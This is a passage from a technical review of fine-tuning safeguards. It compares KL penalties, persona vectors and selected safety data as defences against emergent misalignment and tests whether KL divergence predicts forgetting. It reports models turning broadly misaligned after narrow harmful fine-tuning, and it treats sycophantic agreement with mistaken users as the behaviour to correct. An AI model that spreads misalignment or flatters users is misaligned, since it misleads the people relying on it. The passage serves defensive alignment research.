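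For a two-way choice, the output penalty pulls the log-odds back with a force of p₀ − p, where p₀ is the original probability and p is the current one. The Fisher penalty pulls with a force of p₀(1 − p₀) times the distance the log-odds have moved. When refusals of a dangerous request fall from 99.9% to 50%, the output penalty's force is 0.499 and the Fisher penalty's is 0.0069, which is 72 times weaker. The output penalty also accounts for every interaction between weights and never goes out of date.

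A drawback of the output penalty is that the developer has to keep the prompts available throughout training and run the original model on them. With low-rank adapters, this needs no second copy of the model, because the program can switch the adapter off. Like the Fisher penalty, the output penalty registers changes only on the prompts it uses, and it does not always do better in practice. In McKinney and colleagues' unlearning test, ELM penalised output KL on preserved text but still ended with more than twice K-FADE's divergence on everyday instructions, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

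### Defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences by training Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples in the same four fields. A good defence lets the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach, and keeps its other answers normal. They tested:

- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1, computed on the fine-tuning examples themselves.
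- A penalty on changes in the model's activations, with no weighting by importance.
- A persona vector, the average difference between the model's activations when it follows an "evil" instruction and when it follows a helpful one. The program adds this vector during training, so the weights have less need to move in that direction.
- Mixed-in safety data, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set, which they either drew at random from a general instruction set or selected.

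To select examples, they scored each one by how much less likely its answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the original. They then removed refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent. The table gives their results as percentages of answers, averaged over the four fields.

| Defence | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Incoherent, unrelated questions | Narrow behaviour learned |
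|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Random safety data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected safety data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty and the persona vector prevented most of the spread, but they also blocked a good part of the intended learning. Selected safety data prevented about as much spread without weakening the narrow behaviour, although the model still gave many incoherent answers. The figures are averages across fields, with one training run per field, and the tests used only 24 unrelated questions and 30 on each field's narrow behaviour, so small differences are weak evidence.

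The KL penalty's worst failure came on harmless data. The researchers trained the model on algebra in which symbols such as + and × had exchanged meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with changed meanings, while the KL penalty left the model at 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data, the penalised model did slightly better than the unpenalised one (44.6% against 41.6%). The difference between the two tasks may be because answering in Faroese mostly means copying words from a supplied passage, whereas the algebra contradicts a rule the model already applies with high confidence.

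The complete failure on algebra is still surprising for such a weak penalty. If a model could set each token's probability freely, the combined loss with λ = 0.1 would be lowest when the new token had a probability of roughly 85% to 91%, depending on the order of the two models in the divergence. Perhaps the model can't balance the loss and the penalty this well because its predictions share weights, or perhaps the program summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the loss, which would make the effective λ much larger.

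Correcting sycophancy resembles the algebra task because both contradict something the model does confidently. A developer should therefore compute the KL penalty only on preserved prompts, because on the correction set it directly opposes the correction. The penalty may also have to stay on during later training. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found a little training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to become general.

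Persona vectors require the developer to name the unwanted trait in advance, and they failed badly in reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the stronger of two "evil" vectors added, accuracy fell to 38%. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so a vector that makes those answers worse also degrades the training signal.

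The selection method looks like the most useful idea here for other corrections, because developers can use it to find examples that guard against a known side effect. A developer could train a copy of the model to dispute everything users say, then look for examples whose answers are much less likely under that copy than under the original. Many of these examples should involve users who are right. The damaged copy's training needn't closely match the new training. Kaczér and colleagues used models trained on medical, legal and security advice to choose the examples that protected against the effects of training on insecure code.

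Studies still disagree about whether mixed-in data works reliably. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of this disagreement to how the studies tested for misalignment, because longer evaluation prompts substantially change the measured rate.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

All these methods need examples of behaviour to preserve, or at least a guess about what might go wrong. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose using the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task as a warning sign, which requires neither. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. A curve based on this KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, compared with 71% in language models.

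The Fisher-weighted size of the weight change explained only 58% in the small network, no more than an unweighted measure of size did. This is a poor result, since Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, which gave the weighted measure information that the KL measure lacked. This may be partly because they trained the networks to convergence, which can move the weights well beyond the range where the quadratic formula works.

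They use the law to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning on other people's answers. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written, and this favours solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken claim 90% of the time and corrects it the other 10%. Reweighting its answers so that only the corrections remain gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, with the new distribution as the first argument. A developer could instead train the model to always give one particular correction that it would originally have written once in a million attempts. That model would also correct the user every time, but its KL divergence would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so it would have moved much further from the original.

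Two replies accept that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but question whether KL is the reason. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and measured how much accuracy it lost on average on other tasks, including safety tests. The model lost 28 to 39 points when fine-tuned on a larger model's answers, but at most 3.4 with reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, and the link between KL and forgetting didn't always hold. They attribute the reduced forgetting to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy data.

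One result from Chen, Razin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. In that theory, of all the distributions that solve the task, the one closest to the original model is the distribution of its own correct answers. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on such answers, the models still forgot a great deal. They may have learned the particular answers in the sample more than the distribution behind them. When fresh answers were generated at the start of each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing. A developer could do the same with a correction set, with moderate extra computation.

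Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than a fine-tuned one despite a larger KL. This objection is weaker than it sounds because they tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, measured KL on the old tasks, and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, so the two methods had different starting points. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, also supports the view that reinforcement learning forgets less, using a toy model with one old behaviour and one new one. However, its version of reinforcement learning aims at a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, while fine-tuning on new data alone does not.

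Even if the law holds for general forgetting, it can't detect the most likely over-correction in the running example, which is disputing every claim. If the correction set contains only false claims, a model that disputes everything can give the same answers as one that checks each claim. Their KL divergence from the original model on that set is then also the same, and only prompts with true claims will distinguish them.
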